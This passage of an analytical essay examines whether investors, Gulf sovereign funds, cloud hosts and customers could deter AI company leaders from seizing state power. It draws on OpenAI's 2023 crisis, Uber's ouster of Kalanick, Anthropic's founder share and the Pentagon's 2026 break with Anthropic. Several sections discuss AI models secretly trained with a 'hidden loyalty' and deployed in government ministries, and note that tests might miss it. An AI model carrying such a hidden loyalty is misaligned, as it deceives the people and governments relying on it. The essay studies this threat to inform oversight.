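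They used this leverage to press the board to restore a chief executive it was meant to check. This may not have been a mistake. The directors gave almost no evidence for their charge, and in March 2024 OpenAI reported that an outside law firm, WilmerHale, had traced the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Investors have good reason to object when a company loses its chief executive without explanation, and it would be unfair to infer from this that they would help him seize a state.

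The crisis suggests that when partners can't tell who is right, they trust the chief executive over the board. TIME reports that Anthropic's investors and clients spent that weekend asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there, and that he told them it couldn't. They were worried about losing a chief executive overnight. If a board dismissed a leader because it suspected him of preparing to take power, it might be unable to publish its evidence, and partners might again see only a valuable company in chaos.

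Staff were also the strongest part of the coalition. Davidson and his colleagues fear that AI workers will replace these people, and a chief executive with a loyal AI workforce could survive a letter with 700 signatures. The main remaining threat would be Microsoft cutting off access to its servers, which it did not do in 2023.

### How Uber's investors removed a founder

Investors have also used their power to force out a chief executive. In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former engineer at the ride-hailing company Uber, published an account of sexual harassment there, and other scandals followed. On 20 June, two partners of the venture firm Benchmark brought the founder and chief executive, Travis Kalanick, a letter in which five investors demanded that he resign. He argued for hours and resigned that evening.

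The New York Times reported that the five owned more than a quarter of Uber's shares and controlled about 40% of the votes, because early investors, like founders, held shares with extra votes. Benchmark later put its own share of the votes at 20% and Kalanick's at 16%. The five could not dismiss him on their own, but he needed allies to defeat them, and a public fight would have hurt everyone involved.

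Uber would eventually need more money, but not soon. It had lost $708 million in the first quarter of 2017 and held about $7.2 billion in cash, enough for roughly ten more quarters at that rate. But it lacked a finance chief and a reputation fit for a stock-market listing, which the investors needed to sell their shares. Their letter asked for an experienced finance chief as well as a new chief executive.

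Investors forced Kalanick out as chief executive within a day of the letter, but took seven months from the letter to curb his remaining power. He kept a seat on the board and the right to fill others, and in August Benchmark sued him in Delaware over that right. In September he filled two seats without consulting the rest of the board. The dispute ended only in January 2018, when the Japanese investor SoftBank bought a large stake as part of a deal that also abolished the extra votes. Investors succeeded both times because Kalanick had never secured a majority of the votes for himself.

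### Who can remove Anthropic's leaders

Anthropic's founders secured that majority before they listed the company. The first draft of the prospectus had no special founder share, but a later draft added one, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's newsletter. The single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and gives no claim on profits. Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders, holds the share.

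Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four can direct the share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still take part, and that the share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Founders lose their place if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed "for cause", so in principle six founders could act against a seventh. This arrangement is safer than one founder with a majority because Dario Amodei can't direct the share alone, but outside investors have no part in it.

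A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors and can remove them. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, NDTV Profit notes, so it would have to act through those directors. Founders and public shareholders elect the other three, but in practice the founders choose them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* names Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who chairs the board, as two of the three.

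Investors gave up a seat in the process. Before the listing, holders of preferred shares elected one director, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post also reports that one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October. While that seat was empty, the trust and the shareholders had each chosen three directors, so the trust had no majority, and a vote to dismiss Amodei could have ended in a tie, which would have left him in place.

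Investors who wanted a new chief executive would therefore have to persuade the trustees. In some ways the trustees are better informed than any shareholder, because the company must notify them in advance of certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees vote on these matters through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. In a repeat of November 2023, staff could vote with the founders to defeat the directors again, without having to threaten to resign.

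Amazon and Google have no general votes in Anthropic, and their stakes may make them less willing to use the power they have as its hosts. Each stake was worth more than $100 billion at the offering price of $83 a share (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Amazon had already booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from its stake in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). If Amazon cut off Anthropic's servers because of a suspicion, it would endanger both its stake and its $110 billion contract, which together are worth more than $200 billion. Such a large stake also gives an investor reason to complain early and privately about a leader who might ruin the company, and this may be the most useful thing a strategic investor can do.

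More suppliers have since become shareholders. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside its listing, so each would now lose money by harming the company.

### OpenAI's foundation and its conditional money

OpenAI's non-profit still has formal control. In October 2025 the company reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove those directors. It received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors the rest, though later fundraising has diluted these stakes. Most of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, so the decision to remove him would fall largely to people who serve with him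 there.

Microsoft can't outvote OpenAI's foundation on who sits on the board. It gave up its observer seat in 2024 and now influences OpenAI as a shareholder, a licensee of its technology and a cloud provider from which OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services.

Investors have had more effect through the conditions on their funding. In October 2024 they put in $6.6 billion on condition that they could ask for it back if OpenAI did not change its corporate form within two years. In 2025 SoftBank led a commitment of up to $40 billion, which could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not reorganised by the end of the year. OpenAI reorganised that October. It had planned to end the non-profit's control, but dropped that plan in May after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Investors' conditions had pushed OpenAI towards a looser structure, much as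 the pressure in 2023 had favoured the chief executive, while public officials kept the non-profit's control in place as a check.

Conditional funding can still restrain a company, as it did here within a year on a question of governance. Amazon's investment of up to $50 billion, announced in February 2026, is also conditional, with $15 billion at first and $35 billion once certain conditions are met. An investor could similarly make an instalment depend on outside auditors keeping their access to the company's models.

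### How quickly each tool works

Investors who can't vote leaders out have five other tools. The times in this table are rough estimates, and the first row is based on the cash figures calculated for Anthropic in the previous section.

| Tool | Time until the company feels it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing new money | Until the next fundraising: a year or more at Anthropic, probably less at OpenAI | The company keeps what it has |
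| Holding back an instalment | Weeks to months, when the payment falls due | The investor needs an unmet condition |
| Selling shares | Minutes, for those free to sell | The company loses no cash |
| Suing | Days or weeks for a temporary order, months or years for a judgment | Leaders who seize a state can ignore a court |
| Persuading lenders | Days for new credit, years for bonds already sold | Lenders can rarely demand early repayment without a default |

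An investor who breaks a promise to pay also takes a legal risk. The Legal 500's newsletter describes how the data company Verisk agreed to buy another company for $2.35 billion, then tried to withdraw because a closing condition had failed. A Delaware court found that Verisk's own conduct had caused the failure and ordered it to complete the purchase. Such orders are rare and very unlikely to come in time to fund a coup, but the case may discourage investors from withholding an instalment over a leak or a rumour.

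Lawsuits are most promising while leaders are still changing the company's rules. Cloudflare's founders ended up in court in Delaware when they tried to secure extra control seven years after the company listed, and a shareholder soon challenged a share split that preserves Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta. According to the newsletter, any step affecting a founder's control of a Delaware company now attracts a suit. Anthropic's founders avoided this by writing their share into the charter before the company sold shares to the public. Shareholders can still sue a listed public benefit corporation for neglecting its mission if they hold 2% of it or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,000 Anthropic shares. But the law leaves directors wide discretion, and Israel told TIME that the structure gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

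Lenders have some influence because Anthropic borrows heavily to lease chips. According to thezvi, its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt yields about 8.5%. A governance scandal would make its next lease more expensive within days but would not affect leases already signed.

Conditional instalments and early lawsuits could hurt leaders during a long preparation, provided that the investors understood what they were looking at.

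### Whether a share price disciplines founders

A common defence of founders who can't be outvoted is that the market may still constrain them, because a falling share price makes them poorer and makes it harder for their company to raise money or pay staff in shares.

So far investors have shown little concern about founder control. Anthropic's offering priced above the planned range, and the shares opened at $111.50, about 34% above the offering price, although the prospectus warned buyers that they generally could not affect any vote. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have listed in America since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4. The figures don't show that founder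 control raises returns, because strong companies can demand such terms more easily, but they do suggest that buyers seldom penalize companies for it.

A fall in the share price would cost Anthropic's founders a great deal on paper. Dario Amodei kept about 237 million shares, including options, after the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At $83 each, they are worth about $19.7 billion, but the founders have pledged 80% of their stakes to charity, which leaves him about $3.9 billion. If the price halved, he would still have nearly $2 billion. He would also have less to give away, which may matter more to him, but neither loss looks large to someone who expects to control a government. This pressure is weaker still at OpenAI, since Altman received no shares in the 2025 reorganisation.

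The largest holders can't sell quickly. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days after the listing, and the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% must wait up to 365 days, though some shares are released earlier. The 980 million shares sold to the public are only about 7% of the company. In the first months, trading in those shares sets the price, and Amazon and Google can do little to influence it.

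A share price also reflects expected profit, and a company that is secretly gathering power may look very profitable. If Anthropic or OpenAI placed systems with a hidden loyalty in every ministry, investors would see only the government contracts, and the price would rise. It would fall only when the plot became public, or when leaders did something costly and responsible, such as delaying a model. Thezvi thinks the prospectus plays down the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. If he is right, the prospect of public shareholders had begun to push Anthropic towards less caution before it went public.

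Amodei promised on the day of the listing to take as long as necessary to make AI systems safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' share makes that promise credible because shareholders can't replace him for keeping it, but it also prevents them from replacing him if he breaks it.

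## Gulf state funds as investors in frontier AI companies

Sixteen months before he made that promise, Amodei told his staff in a Slack message of July 2025 that Anthropic could not keep to one of its principles. The company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, he wrote, although this would "enrich dictators". WIRED obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* summarizes it. Both countries are hereditary monarchies whose rulers control the funds he had in mind. Unlike a venture firm, a Gulf fund answers to a government with its own land, electricity, army and intelligence service.

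### What Amodei told his staff

His argument for taking the money was mostly about scale. According to Benzinga, he put the capital available in the Middle East at more than $100 billion and thought it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" without that money.

Dario Amodei had earlier argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, partly so that authoritarian states could not overpower them. In 2024 Anthropic turned down Saudi money, and he cited national security, according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*. He conceded that seeking Gulf investment after this could look hypocritical, and American Bazaar quotes him as wishing that "we weren't in this position". But he called the rule that no bad person should ever benefit from Anthropic's success "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He wanted "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment",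 intended to give foreign investors no leverage over the company.

The message is evidence about whether partners can deter a company's leaders, because a chief executive explains in it to his own staff how the need for money affected him. He expected to fall behind without the money and changed a policy he believed in, so leaders do seem to take the loss of funding seriously. But here the pressure led him to lower a standard. Anthropic had good reason to deny an autocracy any leverage over its decisions, but this safeguard also weakens deterrence, because an investor without leverage can do little if the company's leaders go wrong.

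Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, as Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025) reported, and Anthropic named it as a "significant" investor. QIA invested again in February and May 2026, according to Darasha's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, co-led the $30 billion February round, joined the $65 billion May round and bought more shares when Anthropic listed, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026).

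By the time of its IPO, Anthropic needed Gulf money much less. Its cash in June 2026 equalled 80% of everything it had raised since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and the IPO then added to it. If MGX and QIA refused to invest again, Anthropic might not be affected for years.

Amodei's condition appears to have held, since nobody has reported that a Gulf fund received a board seat or any say over Anthropic's policy. Such a condition could loosen if an investor also becomes an infrastructure partner, as Singapore's state fund GIC did. GIC first bought Anthropic shares in 2025 and owns about 1% of the company. About a year later, in August 2026, it agreed to build data centres with Anthropic and the investment manager Macquarie, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026).

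### Who owns how much

Among the Gulf state funds, MGX has the widest holdings, with shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, which merged with SpaceX in February 2026. The Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate G42 and the state fund Mubadala launched MGX in 2024. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). MGX's latest purchase of OpenAI shares was its fifth follow-on investment in the company, according to *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026), published by the Emirati state news agency WAM.

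Saudi Arabia has mostly backed Musk. Its state AI company, Humain, says in HUMAIN (2026) that it invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before the merger with SpaceX and then received SpaceX shares in exchange. ServerNews' *Humain из Саудовской Аравии инвестировала $3 млрд в стартап xAI Илона Маска* gives a Bloomberg estimate of the resulting stake. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), owns 51% of Humain and the oil company Aramco owns the rest, according to Abdel Azim (2026), in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*. PIF also owns a much larger SpaceX stake directly, according to a filing with the US securities regulator cited in Arab News' *SpaceX makes up 80% of Saudi sovereign wealth fund’s US stock investments*.

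| Investor | Company | What is known about the stake |
|---|---|---|
| MGX | Anthropic | Below 5%; a paper gain of about $20 billion at the first day's close |
| MGX | OpenAI | Size not published; co-led the $122 billion round of March 2026 |
| MGX | SpaceX | Size not published; joined xAI's $20 billion round of January 2026 |
| QIA | Anthropic | Below 5%; joined three rounds |
| QIA | SpaceX | Size not published; joined the same xAI round |
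| Abu Dhabi Investment Council | Anthropic | Below 5% |
| Humain | SpaceX | $3 billion invested; about 0.24% at the merger |
| PIF | SpaceX | 154.15 million shares, worth $23.25 billion on 30 September 2026 |

The 5% ceiling comes from American disclosure rules, which required Anthropic to name its large shareholders in its prospectus. Asianet Newsable found only Amazon and Alphabet named there. SpaceX listed at $135 a share and a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, which implies about 13.1 billion shares, so PIF owns a little over 1%.

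GIC's figures give a rough idea of the size of MGX's Anthropic stake. According to Chong's *‘IPO and beyond’*, GIC paid just over $4.5 billion for shares worth about $15 billion at the offering price. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, they were worth about $17.6 billion, or 3.9 times what GIC had paid. If MGX's shares had risen by the same multiple, a gain of $20 billion would mean that it had paid about $6.9 billion for around 1.5% of the company, a stake now worth $27 billion. MGX may have bought earlier or later than GIC, so the true figure could well be 1% or 3%.

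Stakes of this size give the funds very little formal power. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the general votes, and the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. Spark Capital is the only venture firm known to have had a director on Anthropic's board, and no Gulf fund is known to have had one at any of the three companies. The funds also have a legal reason to stay passive. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign investments for national security risks, can review even a small stake in a sensitive technology company if a foreign government's fund takes a board seat or gains access to unpublished technical information. A fund that stays passive to avoid this review learns little about what a company's internal models can do.

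### If a laboratory's leaders tried to take power

No Gulf fund has faced an attempt by an AI company's leaders to seize a state, so any forecast of how a fund would respond has to start from what it owns and what its country's rulers need. Some of those facts are much better documented than others.

The money at stake matters more to fund managers than to rulers. An MGX stake of $27 billion would be more than a quarter of the $100 billion that the firm hopes to manage. MGX also has investment commitments from institutions in Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North America, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*. WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026) reports that in October the board discussed selling some holdings to pay these investors early. MGX's managers would want to prevent a scandal that made the stake worthless.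 But the sovereign funds of Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE together control more than $4 trillion, and $27 billion is less than 1% of that. Sheikh Tahnoon could accept the loss if he saw a political reason to.

The Gulf states' reliance on the United States is probably a stronger reason for them to oppose an attempt to seize power there. QIA plans to invest $500 billion in the country over a decade, nearly as much as its total assets in 2025, and MGX intends to invest up to 80% of its portfolio there. Qatar hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia need American licences to import the most advanced AI chips. A Gulf government that supported such an attempt would put these ties at risk.

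It would risk it only if the rebels lost. Let p be the chance that a Gulf ruler gives the attempt of succeeding, L the harm of having backed it if it fails, and G the gain from having backed it if it succeeds, both measured against having opposed it. Backing the attempt pays when

p × G > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L ÷ (L + G).

If, to use invented numbers, the harm (L) from backing a failed attempt is four times the gain from backing a successful one, the ruler should back the attempt only if he thinks it more than 80% likely to succeed. If harm and gain are equal, the threshold is 50%. The need for chip licences is a large part of L while the elected government still issues them. Once the plotters look likely to win, they also look likely to control the licences soon, so the same need becomes a reason to befriend them. Like the soldiers in Naunihal Singh's account of coups, a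 foreign ruler would want to be on the winning side, and he has even less reason than they do to commit early. He would therefore most likely respond to an open attempt with a few days of careful silence, which would do nothing to stop it.

Investing in several rival laboratories may both weaken and strengthen a fund's ability to deter any one of them from seizing power. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI at the same time. If one of them seized power, MGX would already be a shareholder in the winner, so it has less to fear from this than an investor with a stake in only one laboratory. But MGX would also lose less money by turning against one laboratory, because customers who left Anthropic, for example, would probably move to OpenAI, where MGX would recover part of its loss. The holdings are documented, but both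 effects are inferences.

There is some evidence that Abu Dhabi wants to be close to whichever company leads. In October MGX's directors expressed satisfaction at being among the largest backers of the companies "setting the pace in AI development". In November Altman signed four agreements there, covering government permits and investment work at Mubadala, among other things (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). But many governments court successful technology companies, and none of this suggests that Abu Dhabi would support a crime to protect its position.

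The idea that Gulf monarchs would be comfortable with one-man rule in America is based almost entirely on reasoning rather than evidence. They govern without competitive national elections and would be less likely than a European pension fund to object on principle. But they may still fear such a seizure of power, because an AI company able to overthrow the American government could overthrow a small Gulf state far more easily, and that state's ministries might be running on the company's models.

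### Data centres on Gulf soil

A state that hosts an AI company's servers can shut them down, which gives it more leverage than a shareholder, who can only sell. In Abu Dhabi, G42 is working with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank on Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster. In Saudi Arabia, Humain and xAI plan to build more than 500 megawatts of data centre capacity and to deploy xAI's Grok models in the kingdom. The Emirati or Saudi authorities could cut the power or send police to such a site within hours, regardless of the contract.

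How much this would hurt depends on how much computing capacity the laboratory has elsewhere. OpenAI announced its American Stargate programme as a ten-gigawatt plan, so the Abu Dhabi cluster would equal about a tenth of it. Losing the cluster would disrupt customers in the region and slow some work, but OpenAI could keep its most important internal systems running in America. Abu Dhabi also has interests in data centres outside the Gulf. MGX and its partners have bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, and MGX expects its portfolio companies to have contracted for more than eight gigawatts by the end of 2026. American courts and police have authority over the sites in the United States, so a foreign shareholder would struggle to order a sudden shutdown there.

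American export conditions limit what the Gulf governments can do with AI chips on their own soil. When the US and the UAE announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones, prevent diversion of American technology, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Each company's allotment is enough for perhaps a tenth of a one-gigawatt site. Chips arrive in batches and later batches need approval, so a government that seized the first ones, or used them to coerce an American company, would risk losing the rest.

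These conditions work less well if a laboratory's leaders look to the Gulf for refuge. If American hosts cut them off, a friendly ruler could offer to keep their models running in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department could refuse further chips and press G42 to shut the site down, but American police could not enter it, and chips already installed would keep working after a licence lapsed. The ruler would face serious consequences if the attempt failed, so the offer would probably come late, once the ruler expected the plotters to win. Even so, leaders who thought such an offer possible would have less to fear from a cutoff at home.

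### Whether small shareholders without votes matter

Many investors would say that funds with one or two per cent of a company and no directors on its board can neither help nor hinder anyone, so their politics don't matter. This is mostly true of Anthropic. Singh reports in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* that more than 300 investors have backed the company. No Gulf fund could outvote the founders or drain the company's cash.

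OpenAI is more exposed because its dealings with Abu Dhabi go well beyond shares. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the company was in talks to raise $30 billion from investors including MGX and the asset manager BlackRock. If the talks succeed and the cluster opens, Abu Dhabi's rulers will influence a funder, a customer and a host of OpenAI. They could withdraw all three together without persuading other partners to join them. That would still have much less effect than what Microsoft or Oracle could do, and the rulers would have to want to do it. Gulf partners probably add only a little to what the leaders of an overt attempt in America have to fear, and the possibility of refuge there offsets some of it.

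Gulf governments might do more against a covert attempt to seize power. Abu Dhabi is spending $3.5 billion to become what it calls the first AI-native government by the end of 2027. If an AI company gave the models it sells there a hidden loyalty, the rulers would be among the victims. They have an intelligence service and a strong motive to have those models tested, and as customers they can ask for access that they could not ask for as passive shareholders. No such request has been reported, and current testing methods might not detect a hidden loyalty.

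## The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 and how customers reacted

The United States government had been an Anthropic customer since 2024. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Anthropic's other customers had to decide whether to keep buying from a company the government had just denounced. This is probably the best-documented case of customers pulling back from an AI company, because the resulting lawsuits made emails, agency orders and sworn estimates of lost sales public.

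### The two limits

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, since March 2025. That July it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The terms of use always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that choose and kill targets without a human decision.

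In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with data about Americans. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two limits, because it can't alter a model or switch it off after delivery. It also can't see the military's prompts, so it might never have known if the military had broken them.

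Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either label the company a danger to the military's supply chain or get Claude without limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel firms to serve national defence. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since a government has no reason to compel the supply of a product it believes an enemy could sabotage. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

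### The order of 27 February

Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m., Trump told all agencies on Truth Social to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Congress created this power so the military could exclude suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage its most sensitive computer systems. As of September, Anthropic was the only American company ever to receive the label, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

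Hegseth also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Anthropic's three large cloud hosts, all sell to the military. Taken literally, his post required them to drop either the Pentagon or Anthropic. If they had dropped Anthropic, most of its customers would have lost Claude.

The law he relied on covers only products that go into national security systems, and the formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March kept to that scope. Two days earlier, Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, had advised contractors that the department could still enforce the wider ban informally. But Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's lawyers had studied the rule and decided the company could keep working with Anthropic on non-defence projects. Nobody has reported that any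 of Anthropic's hosts dropped the company.

A government can ease the assurance problem among partners by ordering every host to act at the same time, so that none has to go first. However, Microsoft responded to the order by consulting its lawyers and adopting an interpretation that let it keep working with Anthropic. A host would have less reason to look for such an interpretation during an open attempt to seize power, but its lawyers would still check the command's legal basis, which could take days.

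Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations, when the company had asked to keep two terms that the Pentagon had accepted for two years. Officials could use the same language about a company that really was seizing power, so partners can't take such an accusation at face value. That company's leaders would dismiss it as politics, and after this episode some partners would believe them.

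### Two lawsuits with opposite results

The government had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Lin | Federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
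| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the order and the designation | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, by two votes to one |
| Position in autumn 2026 | Government's appeal still open | Anthropic's request for a rehearing undecided on 20 November |

Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond before acting. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit judges were more reluctant to interfere. In April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of judges managing military procurement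 in wartime. In September they upheld the designation.

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) points out that the government only had to win once. The FASCSA designation remains in force, and contractors must keep Claude out of the work it covers (The National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration urged the judges to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

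Part of the argument in both courts was close to the question of hidden loyalties. The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but later dropped this claim because Anthropic has no access to a model after delivery. It then argued that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral and political judgments into a model before delivery, which would be a mild form of hidden loyalty. The Pentagon had no evidence that Anthropic had done so or planned to, and it conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each model before use, and that the government had not explained why those tests would fail. According to the law firm's account, the D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could influence it.

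If that ruling stands, the American government can exclude a laboratory from defence work because tampering is possible, without proving a plot. That would make it easier for a very important customer to act early on a real suspicion, but also to punish a company for its views. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a filing by 17 former officials who fear such punishment. They also fear that the ruling will discourage companies from setting safeguards, since any limit the Pentagon dislikes could bring the same penalty.

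### How quickly customers left

Civilian agencies began to drop Claude within hours. The dates below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

| Agency | What it did | Days after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude | 0 |
| General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies | Suspended Claude on a shared government AI service | 0 |
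| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise Claude | 1 |
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended access | 4 |
| Treasury | Announced the end of all use, then removed Claude | 3 to 7 |
| Pentagon | Ordered Claude off all its systems by 1 September | Up to 186 |

Most of these agencies could do without Claude for a while. The Pentagon, which had called Claude a threat, gave itself the longest time to remove it. It was reportedly using Claude to process intelligence and targeting data in the war with Iran (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sues the Pentagon after being labeled a threat to national security*). An analyst quoted by Semafor expected the removal to be "painful".

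OpenAI struck its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks, Nolan reports, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) adds that the deal covered the Pentagon's classified network. OpenAI appeared to accept the terms that Anthropic had refused, although it said that other safeguards would have the same effect. It later admitted that the announcement had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and reopened some of the terms. Hegseth had told Amodei on 24 February that he had many other suppliers, and the speed of OpenAI's deal suggests that this was true. With a rival available, the Pentagon had little to lose by threatening Anthropic, and Anthropic's refusal could not keep AI out of surveillance or weapons if other suppliers were willing.

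The break was never complete. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, his under-secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would deploy Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, for defensive work. By the middle of the month, according to news reports that Judge Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. Her injunction had by then suspended the ban, which allowed the agencies to return but didn't require them to. If a laboratory has a model that customers can't get elsewhere, even a hostile customer may come back within weeks, and a company whose AI was far ahead of its rivals' could count on customers returning.

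### Sworn losses and rising sales

Private customers reacted more slowly than the agencies, and what outsiders know about their reactions comes mostly from Anthropic. When the company sued, three of its executives described the damage in sworn statements, and The Standard carried a Reuters list of their claims. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of public-sector business, expected Anthropic to immediately lose more than $150 million a year from existing and anticipated Pentagon contracts. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, thought Anthropic could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other firms that depend on the Pentagon. He said the damage could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

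Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, gave specific examples. One customer paused a $15 million contract, and another cut a $10 million contract to $5 million because of the dispute. A partner replaced Claude with a rival's model in work for the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected sales. Two finance firms would not sign deals worth a combined $80 million without a right to cancel. That right gives a customer more leverage over the laboratory after signing, because it can leave quickly.

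When its executives made these statements, Anthropic was in litigation and had to persuade a judge that it faced harm a later victory could not repair. According to Semafor, it had publicly insisted a few days earlier that the designation would have little effect on its business. Both claims could be sincere, because Rao's figure allowed for customers reading Hegseth's ban as broadly as possible. The large totals are forecasts by an interested party. The individual deals are better evidence because they show what customers had already done, though Anthropic chose which ones to mention.

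More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic about the consequences of dealing with it. That was about one in 3,000 of the more than 300,000 business customers Bloomberg reported, though those who asked were probably among the larger ones. By contrast, many consumers signed up for Claude to support the company.

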